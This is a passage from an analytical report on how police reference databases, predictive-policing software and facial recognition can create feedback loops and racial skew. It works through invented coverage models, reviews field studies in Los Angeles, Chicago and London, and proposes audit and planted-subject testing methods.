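The urn model can't show which claim is right, because a reference database of people has a limit that a list of incidents lacks. A street can produce any number of records, but a person is either enrolled or not, so a second arrest renews the record without raising the group's coverage. As coverage approaches 100 percent, fewer people remain to add.

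In this illustration with invented numbers, two groups have the same number of offenders, who offend equally often. Every year the police arrest and enrol 10 percent of the unenrolled offenders in group A and 5 percent of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol group A's streets more. A ratio of two is plausible given the racial gap in DNA collection that Murphy and Tong estimated, although their estimate is for whole populations, not offenders. Enrolled offenders face the same yearly risk of arrest from patrols as unenrolled offenders in their group, plus 30 percentage points from database searches. Each year, 10 percent of the records of people who weren't rearrested lapse.

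Coverage stops changing when the number of new records equals the number that lapse. If *a* is the yearly arrest rate of unenrolled offenders, this happens when coverage is

*a* / (*a* + 0.10 × (1 − *a* − 0.30))

Enrolment in group A settles at 62.5 percent of offenders, the level at which the police add as many records in a year as are lost. Of every 1,000 offenders, 375 are then unenrolled, and the police enrol 37.5 of them in a year. Of the 625 enrolled, 60 percent avoid arrest, and a tenth of those, also 37.5, lose their records. By the same reasoning, enrolment in group B settles at 43.5 percent.

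The average offender's yearly risk of arrest is *a* plus 30 points times coverage. If the database starts empty, the figures develop like this:

| Years since the database opened | Coverage, A | Coverage, B | Arrest risk, A | Arrest risk, B | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 36.4% | 19.9% | 20.9% | 11.0% | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 51.6% | 30.7% | 25.5% | 14.2% | 11.3 | 1.8 |
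| 20 | 60.6% | 39.7% | 28.2% | 16.9% | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| In the long run | 62.5% | 43.5% | 28.8% | 18.0% | 10.7 | 1.6 |

Without searches, the risks would stay at 10 and 5 percent. Searches widen the gap between the groups from 5 points to about 11 because they add more risk where coverage is higher. The ratio of the risks still falls from 2 to 1.6 because coverage is less unequal than the patrols that created it. Group A has fewer people left to enrol, and searches keep records in both groups active.

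Critics and defenders of such a database could therefore both quote correct figures. A defender could say that searching made enforcement more equal in relative terms. A critic could say that out of every 1,000 offenders in each group, the police now arrest 107 more from group A than from group B, up from 50 more before. The critic's figure seems more relevant to whether the burden on a community has grown.

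The 30-point figure is probably too high. In the Danish study of DNA enrolment, being in the database raised the chance that police identified an offender by only 3 to 4 points per crime. With 3.5 points instead of 30, the gap would grow from 5 points to 5.6, and the ratio would be 1.9. Face searches of ordinary shop footage may eventually add much more than DNA did in 2005, but no study has measured an increase near 30 points for them.

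The illustration also leaves out the deterrent effect of enrolment. Deterrence would reduce arrests most in group A, where more offenders are enrolled, and so narrow the gap.

### When the loop doesn't level off

Coverage has a limit, so a loop that runs only through the database levels off. This loop is weaker than the urn's, where the busier area can end up with every patrol. But in the illustration, the police patrol and search the same way every year, regardless of their records. The result can change if they allocate patrols or searches by past arrests.

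Keep the invented numbers, and suppose the police have a fixed amount of effort to share out. The patrols amount to 15 points of arrest risk, so far split 10 to 5, and the searches amount to 60 points, so far split 30 to 30. Each year the police may now divide either or both in proportion to each group's share of the previous year's arrests. The long-run risks are:

| What follows last year's arrests | Arrest risk, A | Arrest risk, B |
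|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| Patrols only | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Searches only | 46.6% | 8.4% |
| Patrols and searches | 66.4% | 0% |

In the second row, where only the patrols follow arrests, the skew disappears over decades. Arrests from searches are split less unequally between the two groups than arrests from patrols, so they pull the patrols back toward an even split, much as reported incidents do in the urn. This happens only if the police count both kinds of arrest. If patrols followed only their own arrests, the 10 to 5 split would persist forever.

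When only searches are allocated by past arrests, the ratio between the groups rises from 1.6 to 5.6 and then levels off, but when patrols are too, it keeps rising. The same amount of searching produces more arrests in group A because more of its offenders are enrolled, so group A gets a larger share of the next year's searches and patrols. The difference in coverage has the same effect here as the difference in crime rates had in the urn model, even though both groups offend at the same rate. In the fifth year after the switch, group A accounts for 86 percent of arrests, up from 61 percent before it.

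No police force follows such a rule exactly, and officers respond to calls from the public wherever they come from. The calculation still shows what to look for. The feedback debate usually focuses on patrols, but in a system with a reference database, how police allocate searches can matter more.

### How past records can direct searches

A police force that sites cameras where its records show the most crime, or where it expects to find people on its watchlist, is using past records to decide where to search. The cameras film more offences there, the software finds more matches, and the arrests appear to justify the choice. Such an arrest might look like an independent report because no patrol was present, but it behaves like a discovered incident because it depended on where the camera was. Shops can do the same. Rite Aid's choice of stores made people in some areas more likely both to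 be added to its watchlist and to set off an alert later.

Officers can add someone to a gang list such as CalGang for associating with a person already on it, so the entry rate rises with coverage. If every 10 points of coverage added 1 point to a group's yearly arrest rate in the illustration, coverage would still settle, at 77 percent in group A and 67 percent in group B. The groups would end up closer together, but only because both would be nearly fully listed. The calculation covers only offenders, but officers can also list a friend who has done nothing wrong, so a gang list could grow to include everyone officers might see with a listed person.

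Chicago's "heat list" sent officers directly to people instead of waiting for a search. Lum and Isaac describe Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man whom a police commander visited in late 2013 to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. The department had used location and arrest data to identify about 400 people, including McDaniel, who it predicted might be involved in violence. Such a visit isn't an arrest, but officers who know a person's name and address from the list have a reason to notice him again.

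In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face match. Officers took his mugshots, fingerprints and a DNA sample before detectives noticed the next day that he wasn't the man in the video, according to Nautilus' *The Bias in the Machine* (2020). One mistake thus produced material for three reference databases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes another false match, after which police jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

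How much such mistakes enlarge a database depends on which gallery the police searched. A search of custody photographs can return only people who are already enrolled, so a wrongful arrest renews an existing record, as it did for Alvi Choudhury, and may postpone its deletion, but doesn't raise the group's coverage. Searches of passport or licence photographs and matches from live cameras can lead the police to people who have no police record. These mistakes add new people to the database, most often from groups that already have many members on the watchlist or among the people searched for.

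Confirmed wrongful arrests are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of arrests that supply custody galleries each year, so they probably do little to skew those galleries. Errors have more effect on a small watchlist. If a shop's staff wrongly enrol a regular customer, the system can flag that person on every later visit, and each confrontation gives the staff another reason to keep the entry.

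## Whether the loop appears in real deployments

Models of the feedback loop use invented or borrowed rates, so we can't use them to measure how strong the loop is in an actual police force. Field studies come closer, but each covers only one or two steps of the loop.

### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department got a daily map marked with twenty boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol whenever they had time to spare. Each day's map came, at random, from either the algorithm that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug records or one of the division's crime analysts. The officers didn't know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

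Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. The table gives the Black share of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people, first in the whole division and then inside the boxes:

| Division | Whole division, analyst days | Whole division, algorithm days | Boxes, analyst days | Boxes, algorithm days |
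|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 6% (2 of 33) | 15% (9 of 61) |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 26% (9 of 34) | 26% (15 of 57) |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 70% (71 of 102) | 76% (158 of 208) |

Neither comparison showed a statistically significant change in the racial shares. The result for whole divisions is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points in Southwest. But the boxes produced only 3 percent of all arrests on analyst days and 6 percent on algorithm days, so even a large skew inside them would barely change a division's total. The result for the boxes is much less precise. In Southwest, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point fall in the Black share to a 17-point rise.

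Police made 326 arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, nearly double the 169 on analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's more accurate predictions, since its boxes also had 3,672 recorded crimes, against 1,699 in the analysts' boxes. Arrests per 100 crimes were about 9 on algorithm days and 10 on analyst days. The explanation is reasonable, but if the patrols themselves discovered some of those crimes, comparing arrests per crime would hide some of the patrols' effect on arrests, because each discovery adds to both counts.

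Several authors of the original 2015 paper on the trial held a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote the paper. Because the maps were chosen at random, the comparison is hard to bias, whoever did the analysis.

A more serious limitation is that the trial compared the algorithm with analysts who worked from the same police records. If earlier patrols had skewed those records so that one neighbourhood appeared to have twice its true share of crime, the algorithm and the analysts would both send officers there. The trial would then find no difference in arrests between algorithm days and analyst days, even though both maps were skewed.

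Any new feedback would also affect both sides of the comparison. If an officer discovered a crime on an algorithm day, the analyst had that record when drawing a map the next week. A skew that built up over time would therefore appear in both maps, and the trial couldn't detect it, however large. The trial was also short, with between 124 and 234 usable days in each division. Finally, police learn of burglary and car theft mostly from victims' reports, and the urn model predicts the weakest loop for such crimes.

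Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that their study gives no guidance on whether arrests are biased to begin with, and they think pessimism may be warranted about a system that learns from arrests or from offences that officers choose whether to pursue. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that replacing an analyst with an algorithm trained on reported property crime doesn't noticeably change the racial mix of a division's arrests in the short run.

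### Where officers spend their time

Researchers can observe more directly whether patrols affect who gets into the records. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, used anonymous location data from phones in 21 large American cities over ten months of 2017. They picked out nearly 10,000 officers by looking for phones that left home, went to a police station, moved around the city, and returned to the station before going home.

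Chen and colleagues found that officers spent 3.6 percent more time in a neighbourhood for every additional 10 percentage points in its share of Black residents. The difference was still about 3.4 percent after the researchers controlled for income, education, homicides and other factors. Homicides are a good control because police usually learn of a killing whether or not they patrol nearby.

In the six cities that publish the locations of arrests, the time officers spent in each neighbourhood statistically explained 57 percent of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents. The rest came from officers making more arrests per hour there. The chance of arrest, which helps determine a group's share of a database, therefore seems to vary with police presence. The phone data can't show why officers went to those neighbourhoods. They might have gone because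 of past records, calls from residents or a commander's judgement. Arrests may also account for some of the time officers spent there, since making an arrest keeps an officer in the area for a while.

### Being on Chicago's list

Chicago's "heat list", which included Robert McDaniel, is the clearest case of a list that changed what happened to the people on it. The first version, from March 2013, named 426 people, and the list was officially called the Strategic Subjects List. The algorithm gave people higher scores the more of their co-arrestees later became homicide victims, and it also counted the co-arrestees of their co-arrestees. Only people who had been arrested could receive a score, which was meant to predict who would be killed rather than who would shoot someone.

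Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, took advantage of an untidy selection process. Each district was supposed to get its own twenty highest scorers, and headquarters staff then used their discretion, so many people with high scores stayed off the list. The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim. Their scores were on average far lower than those of the listed people, so the researchers gave the most weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests and score. They then compared the two groups over the following year:

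| Outcome within a year | Ratio, listed people to similar unlisted people | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer filled in a contact card | 1.48 | Yes |
| Arrest for any offence | 1.22 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 | No |

A contact card is a note an officer makes after dealing with someone, so being on the list produced more police records even without an arrest. If the ratios are odds ratios, as the method suggests, the effect is smaller than it looks. About 77 percent of the listed people had a card, and a ratio of 1.48 would imply about 69 percent for similar people off the list. Officers may also simply have filled in more cards for people their commanders had told them to watch.

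The extra contact didn't explain the extra arrests for shootings. The police said that after a shooting, they looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. If so, officers were using the list as a reference database, which gave an advantage to shooters who weren't on it. People the algorithm had picked out as likely victims became early suspects.

The evidence for this is thin. The ratio of 2.88 comes from nine listed people arrested for shootings, against five in the matched group, and it is one significant result among several tests. Headquarters staff also used their own intelligence to choose names, so the listed people may have been more involved in violence in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, the result is in the direction the coverage relation predicts.

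The first version of the list ignored contact cards, so the extra cards couldn't raise anyone's score and create a loop. New arrests could raise a score if officers arrested a listed person together with somebody who was later killed, but listing had no clear effect on arrests overall. Saunders and colleagues evaluated one version of the list for one year, but a loop would show up in later versions.

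### Cities with and without facial recognition

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared arrest rates in 1,136 American cities in 2016. They weighted the cities so that those whose police used facial recognition were compared with similar cities whose police didn't. Black arrest rates were higher and white arrest rates lower where the police had the technology. The difference was larger for adults than for minors.

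Johnson and colleagues conclude that facial recognition contributes to the disparity. But police forces choose whether to buy it, and whatever leads a force to buy it might also affect its arrests, a problem called *confounding*. A city that concentrates officers in Black neighbourhoods might also be keener on surveillance technology, and would have a wide racial gap in arrests even without facial recognition. The weighting can balance cities only on measured factors. Few police departments keep detailed data on where their officers are during a shift, as Chen and colleagues note, so a study of more than a thousand cities could hardly adjust for it. With only one year of data, the study also can't show whether the gap existed before the police bought the software.

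The drop in white arrests is the strangest result. Face searches add arrests, so a gallery with more Black people in it should lead to more Black arrests but not fewer white ones. One possible explanation is that police have a fixed amount of time and following up matches takes them away from other work, much as in Harcourt's ratchet effect. Confounding would explain the drop at least as easily. The difference is larger for adults, which is some evidence for a real effect because the tool mostly searches photographs of adults.

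Two of the researchers, writing in Scientific American's *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*, suspect that the causes are too few Black faces in the training data, officers who believe the software doesn't make mistakes, and officers who follow its suggestions more readily when these match a stereotype. Comparing arrest rates between cities can't separate these causes. None of them requires a feedback loop, so even solid evidence that facial recognition widens the racial gap in arrests wouldn't show that the gap keeps growing.

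### When victims' reports are the source of the skew

Training the software on victims' reports, which is often proposed as a remedy for the loop, can also misdirect patrols. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated crime in Bogotá, using a survey that had asked residents of each district how often they were victims and how often they went to the police. They then trained a common kind of hotspot model on the reported crimes. Predicted hotspots moved toward districts where people report more, so some districts would get too many patrols and others too few, even though the training data included no crimes discovered by officers.

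Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and victims report 60 in the first and 30 in the second. Patrols allocated according to these records will split two to one. If those patrols discover another 30 crimes a month, they will find 20 in the first district and 10 in the second, bringing the records to 80 and 40, which is still two to one. Victim reports prevent the runaway feedback of the urn model, but they keep patrols tied to reporting rates, so the split doesn't return to even.

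This selection effect stays constant from year to year unless policing changes people's willingness to report. Residents might report more when they see officers around, which would create a second loop, or they might stop calling a force they have come to distrust, which would send patrols elsewhere. The Baltimore simulation doesn't settle this, because Semsar and colleagues gave every neighbourhood the same chance of reporting. They also left out any effect of patrols on crime, and expect that the direction of the bias could flip over longer runs.

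Most crime records come from reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims or witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports and officers at the scene about 6 percent. Uneven reporting is therefore probably a bigger source of skew than the patrol loop for crime as a whole, though drug offences are an obvious exception. The police also choose which reports to record. The same paper describes research in Kensington, where police tended to accept middle-class complaints and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

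*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reports with those of similar areas. A mismatch is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't measure how much crime went unreported. The method bases similarity on the crime records, so areas that all under-report in the same way would show no mismatch.

### When biased searches make a group look safer

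*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that more enforcement against a group can make the group look better in the data, the opposite of the effect described so far.

Suppose officers stop 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 180 in each group are carrying something illegal. In each group, 200 people look very suspicious, and half of them are carrying. Another 300 look mildly suspicious, and one in five of them is carrying. Of the remaining 500, one in 25 is carrying. In group B, the officers search only the people who look very suspicious. They are biased against group A, so there they also search the people who look mildly suspicious.

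| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carrying something illegal | 180 | 180 |
| Searched | 500 | 200 |
| Caught | 160 | 100 |
| Caught per 100 searched | 32 | 50 |
| Caught per 100 stopped | 16 | 10 |

A model that predicts who is carrying, trained on the people the officers searched, will rate members of group A at 32 percent and members of group B at 50 percent, so it will favour the group that the officers treated worse. More bias against group A would make the model favour it even more. If the officers had searched everyone in group A, its rate would have been 18 percent. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

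The reversal depends on the officers acting on how suspicious people looked without recording it. If they had recorded it, the model would compare very suspicious people in one group with very suspicious people in the other and find the same 50 percent in both.

The reversal also depends on leaving out the people who weren't searched. If the model predicts *arrest* instead, everyone the officers didn't search counts as not arrested. Group A then looks 1.6 times as risky as group B, as the last row of the table shows, even though the officers and the people are the same. The reversal can also fail if bias affects the recorded outcome in another way, for instance if officers arrest members of group A for an amount of cannabis they would overlook in group B. Rambachan and Roth distinguish bias in who enters the sample, which can reverse, from bias in the measured outcome, which the model inherits.

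Most of the systems in this report inherit the selection effects in police records. A custody gallery holds only people the police arrested. Predictive policing software treats a street with no patrols and no reports as a street with no crime. Chicago's list scored people by their arrests. The feedback loop matters more for a tool that advises officers on whom to search at a traffic stop and learns from the results of those searches.

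In such a tool the feedback could even correct itself. If the officers followed the model, searching only the very suspicious people in group A and searching more widely in group B, the next year's figures would be 50 percent for A and 32 percent for B, and the model would shift back toward group A. Finding the true rate, which is 18 percent in both groups, would still require searching some people at random.

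### Who is on live watchlists, and where the cameras go

Live facial recognition is the closest thing to a current test, because the police choose both the names on the watchlist and the places where the cameras are used. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Arrests were fewer than half of alerts, which fits Big Brother Watch's (2025) complaint that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

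Police watchlists are long and don't only contain wanted people. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists watchlists of roughly 8,700 to 9,400 names for operations last winter. It records the place and the number of faces, alerts and arrests, but not ethnicity. Biometric Update's *More missing children than transparency in UK police live facial recognition watchlists* reports that children under 18 appeared at least 1,600 times on the lists of six forces, and the Metropolitan Police couldn't supply full numbers.

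Green Party researchers at the London Assembly counted 180 facial recognition deployments in London in 2024, 92 of them in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the city as a whole. The citywide share is 13.5 percent, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon*. It was 40 percent in Thornton Heath, 36 percent in Northumberland Park and 34 percent around Deptford High Street, three of the sites named in Hackney Citizen's *Zoë Garbett urges Met to 'immediately stop' use of 'invasive' facial recognition* (2026).

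The count of 92 out of 180 is weaker evidence than it seems. Black Londoners are concentrated in certain parts of the city, so probably fewer than half of areas have an above-average share of Black residents, and randomly chosen sites would give a figure below 51 percent. But nobody can say how far below without knowing the areas, and residents aren't the same as the people who walk past a camera outside a station. Hyphen (2024) reports that StopWatch, a campaign group, questioned the fairness of the technology because there was no ethnic breakdown of the faces scanned.

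The local news site South West Londoner reports that the force attributes the demographic imbalance in its alerts to the location of the cameras, which it sends to crime hotspots. So past records decide where the police search. The site also reports that the arrests are not distributed across London the way offences are, as one would expect if arrests can only happen where there is a camera.

Location probably doesn't explain the false alerts, though. Eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. None of the ten was arrested, and officers didn't stop four of them. Even if 40 percent of passers-by had been Black, as in Thornton Heath, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts. Either the software is worse at telling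 Black faces apart, or the watchlists contain so many Black people that a Black passer-by has more lookalikes on them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on the ethnic make-up of both the watchlists and the crowds.

Results also vary widely by location. A fixed-camera pilot in Croydon scanned over 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* notes that 37 of those arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions. At least a fifth of the arrests were therefore of people the courts already had on record. London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a separate trial and made no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*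 (2026).

The Metropolitan Police plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. It therefore isn't allocating cameras strictly by past arrests, which would send them all back to Croydon.

### Observed links and simulated links

Taken link by link, the evidence for the loop is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Past records decide where police look | Los Angeles patrol maps, London camera sites | Observed |
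| More police time goes with more arrests | Chen and colleagues, six cities | Observed, as a correlation |
| Being on a list raises the chance of arrest | Saunders and colleagues in Chicago, the Danish DNA reform | Observed, on small numbers in Chicago |
| A mistaken match adds a record | Alvi Choudhury, Robert Williams | Observed in single cases |
| The added records change where police look next | Oakland, Baltimore and the urn model | Simulated |
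| The skew grows from year to year | Oakland, Baltimore and the urn model | Simulated |

The loop could be weak even if every link exists, because each link may pass on only part of what it receives. Suppose a force gives one area 10 percent more patrol time than it should. If that produces 5 percent more arrests, and the force responds with 2.5 percent more patrols, each round adds a quarter of what the previous round added, and the excess settles at about 13 percent. If each round added the full 10 percent again, the excess would keep growing.

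Chen and colleagues' data bear on the first half of that calculation, from patrols to arrests. None of these studies measures the second half, which is how much a police force moves its officers or cameras when last year's arrests go up. Police forces could estimate this from a few years of their own deployment logs and the arrest records that were available when commanders made each decision.

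## Inspecting the database and testing the search

An auditor with access to a police system can count who is in the reference database and run searches whose right answers are known in advance, neither of which is possible with published arrest statistics.

### Counting who is enrolled

In a *composition audit*, the auditor counts the people in a database by group, and ideally also by year of entry, reason for entry and legal basis for keeping the record. Published studies and audits have done parts of this. Murphy and Tong counted DNA profiles by race. The California State Auditor counted CalGang entries by race and by the criteria officers had used, and looked for records with deletion dates beyond the legal limit. Combining all four breakdowns in one audit is a proposal rather than an established practice.

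The legal basis matters because unlawful records can hide a skew as well as cause one. Say a gallery holds 10,000 people from each of two groups, and the auditor finds that the police should have deleted 1,000 of the first group's records and 4,000 of the second's. The gallery looks balanced only because the police wrongly kept more of the second group's records, and that group would make up 40 percent of a lawful gallery.

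An auditor who counts images on the Police National Database (PND) gives extra weight to people the police have photographed often. A random sample of people would be enough to estimate each group's share of the gallery. With 2,000 people, the estimate for a group that makes up 10 percent of the gallery would usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the truth. If the auditor samples images instead, someone with five photographs is five times as likely to be drawn as someone with one, so that person should get a fifth of the weight. The auditor also needs to know whether the person or an officer chose each ethnic label, because labels can be systematically wrong, as Florida's tiny count of Hispanic DNA profiles shows.

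### What to compare the count with

The choice of comparison, or *benchmark*, can greatly change the result of an audit. South Wales Police's figures are an example, although they describe the people officers searched for, not the people on file. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that in 2025 officers photographed 257 adults and 14 children with a smartphone and searched for their faces. Big Brother Watch, which obtained the data, found that 24 percent of the people selected were from ethnic minorities, or about 65 of the 271. Ethnic minorities make up about 7 percent of the area's residents and 11 percent of the people arrested there. If officers had selected people in proportion to the resident population, they would have scanned about 19 people from ethnic minorities. If they had selected in proportion to arrests, they would have scanned about 30.

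Officers scanned ethnic minority residents at 4.2 times the rate of other residents. Per arrest, the ratio was still 2.6. The margin of error on the 24 percent is about 5 points, so chance doesn't explain either gap. The force said the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach.

Two other benchmarks avoid relying on police decisions. One is the offenders whom victims describe, and the other is what people admit to in surveys. The table compares all four for an invented city where group A makes up 30 percent of the gallery:

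| Benchmark | Group A's share of the benchmark | Gallery share ÷ benchmark share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10% | 3.0 | Every group offends at the same rate |
| Self-reported offending | 12% | 2.5 | Every group answers equally honestly, and the survey reaches them equally well |
| Offenders described by victims | 18% | 1.7 | Victims see the offender and identify the group correctly |
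| Arrests | 25% | 1.2 | The police arrest every group's offenders at the same rate |

Arrests are a poor benchmark for a gallery built from arrests. If the police arrest one group's offenders twice as often as another's, that group's share rises in both the arrests and the gallery, and the ratio of the two shares stays near 1. A ratio well above 1 does, however, point to a difference that arose after the arrest, such as slower deletion of one group's photographs. The ratio of 1.2 is therefore useful for checking retention rules, though ideally it would be calculated separately for each year of arrests.

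Victims can describe only offenders they saw, which includes those in most robberies but few burglaries. A survey of victims is a better source for these descriptions than police files, since some victims never go to the police. Self-reports can cover crimes that nobody noticed, which is why Lum and Isaac used them for drug use in Oakland. They are probably less reliable for serious violence, because people have more reason to hide it and few people in ordinary household surveys have committed it. Household surveys also miss people in prison, many of whom are in the gallery.

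Coverage is the share of offenders who are in the database, so estimating it requires victims' descriptions or self-reports, both of which are flawed. Residents are the better benchmark for measuring the risk of a false match across a whole group, because an innocent person's risk doesn't depend on how many others in the group have offended. Since the two benchmarks suit different questions, an auditor who publishes only one is choosing which question matters.

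### Signs that a skew is growing

A single count can't show whether a skew is constant or growing. The measures below are proposals, not published practice, and each requires data that many police forces don't keep.

To see whether the ratio between the groups' coverage has changed, the auditor needs a log of deletions or a count saved at the end of each year. Sorting the current gallery by year of entry is misleading if the police have deleted one group's old records faster than another's, because the entries from 2015 will then look more skewed than they were when the police made them.

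The auditor should also divide each year's new records by the number of offenders who weren't yet enrolled. In the earlier illustration, the police each year arrest 10 percent of the unenrolled offenders in group A and 5 percent of those in group B. This produces 100 new records per 1,000 offenders in group A and 50 in group B in the first year, but 37.5 and 28.3 a year in the long run. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.3 even though the police treat unenrolled people exactly as before, because group A has fewer people left to enrol. Dividing by unenrolled offenders gives a ratio of 2 every year, so the auditor wouldn't mistake the effect of past enrolment for fairer policing.

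Auditors should report both the ratio and the difference, since the two can move in opposite directions, as they did for the arrest risks in that illustration. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts offenders who are in the database or those who are missing from it. Suppose coverage rises from 60 to 90 percent in group A and from 30 to 60 percent in group B. The ratio of coverage falls from 2 to 1.5 and the difference stays at 30 points, but offenders from group B go from 1.75 times to 4 times as likely as those from group A to be missing. An auditor could correctly describe the disparity as shrinking, constant or growing. Publishing all four coverage figures lets readers check the description.

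Police could also record how each entry began, for example with a patrol, a call from the public, a database search or a live camera alert. Suppose 1,000 people enter the gallery each year, and group A makes up 60 percent of those who enter after ordinary arrests and 80 percent of those who enter after an alert. If alerts lead to 50 of the 1,000 entries, group A's share of new records is 61 percent. If they lead to 300, it is 66 percent. The mix within each type of entry hasn't changed, so the auditor can attribute the whole rise to the growing use of alerts. If group A's share had instead risen among people entering after ordinary arrests, the auditor would look for a change in patrols or in offending.

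The reason for an entry is easy to record wrongly. If the custody record for Alvi Choudhury's second photograph lists only a burglary arrest, an auditor would count the photograph as an ordinary entry, even though a face search led to the arrest. Police should label entries that came from a face search or from a patrol that followed a software forecast. They should also mark whether a record is a person's first, because only first records raise coverage.

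The search log can show whether the software keeps wrongly returning the same people. Suppose that a year's searches return 50,000 wrong candidates from a gallery of a million people. If they were spread at random, about 20 people would come up three times or more. If the log shows 500 such people, either some faces attract false matches or the police repeatedly search for similar-looking people. An auditor could then find out how many of the 500 the police had questioned or arrested. Such a log is also a list of people whom the software wrongly connected with crimes, so only the auditor should be able to search it by name.

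### Testing with planted subjects

Police records can't show whom the software missed. In a *planted-subject test*, the testers use volunteers whose identity they know, who walk past a camera or supply photographs. The testers enrol only some of them. Searches for the enrolled volunteers give the true positive identification rate (TPIR), and searches for the others give the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The laboratory tests of the PND and the field test in Essex both used this published method.

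A field test includes everything between the person and the alert, such as the lighting, the camera angle and the threshold. It can also include the officers' judgement, if they don't know who the volunteers are. But it can't measure coverage, because the testers choose whom to enrol.

Measuring the TPIR takes a manageable number of volunteers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between 55 percent in one group and 45 percent in another, testers need about 390 independent passes from each group. False matches are much rarer, so measuring them takes many more searches. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent searches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A test without errors therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above 3/*n*. Comparing groups is harder still:

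| Error rate | Error-free searches needed to rule it out | Searches per group needed to tell it from twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

Most tests are effectively smaller than they look, because testers usually search several photographs of each volunteer, and a volunteer who resembles someone in the gallery may cause an error every time. If each volunteer supplies *m* searches and the results for one person have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of searches is roughly the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Idemia software had 3,914 non-mated searches from 401 volunteers, or nearly ten each. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 1,080 independent searches. An error-free result would then rule out only rates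 above 0.28 percent, compared with 0.08 percent if every search were independent.

Ordinary deployments can test a search on far more faces than volunteers can provide. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) mentions a five-month trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia, in which police scanned 1,380,882 faces and counted nine incorrect alerts, or one for every 153,000 faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. The choice of denominator matters, because the trial led to 122 arrests, and if each followed a separate correct alert, the nine errors could be as much as 7 percent of all alerts. Neither figure helps much in assessing fairness, since nine errors are too few to compare groups and the police would also need to know the ethnic make-up of the crowd. The faces scanned may also belong to far fewer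 people, since commuters may pass the same camera every day.

A force also can't use crowds to measure misses, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past. It therefore needs volunteers to measure misses and crowds to measure false alerts.

### Testing with the real gallery

The National Physical Laboratory balanced its PND test gallery, so its result doesn't show how an unbalanced gallery would affect searches. In the earlier example with a 90/10 gallery, a laboratory that tested only with a balanced gallery would have declared the software fair, although a search for someone from group A was 4.6 times as likely to return a wrong person.

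Testers could measure the missing effect by searching the same volunteers' photographs against three galleries: a balanced gallery of 180,000 images, a random sample of 180,000 images from the real PND, and the whole PND. The volunteers would be people the police have never photographed, so any match would be an error. The first two galleries are the same size, so a change in a group's FPIR between them would come from the make-up of the PND. A further change with the whole PND would come from its size.

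This design, also a proposal, would require volunteers to agree to police searches of their faces and the force to promise not to act on the results. At strict thresholds, it would need the same large samples as any other test of rare errors. At looser thresholds, where the current software returned strangers in several percent of searches, a few hundred volunteers might be enough to show a large effect.

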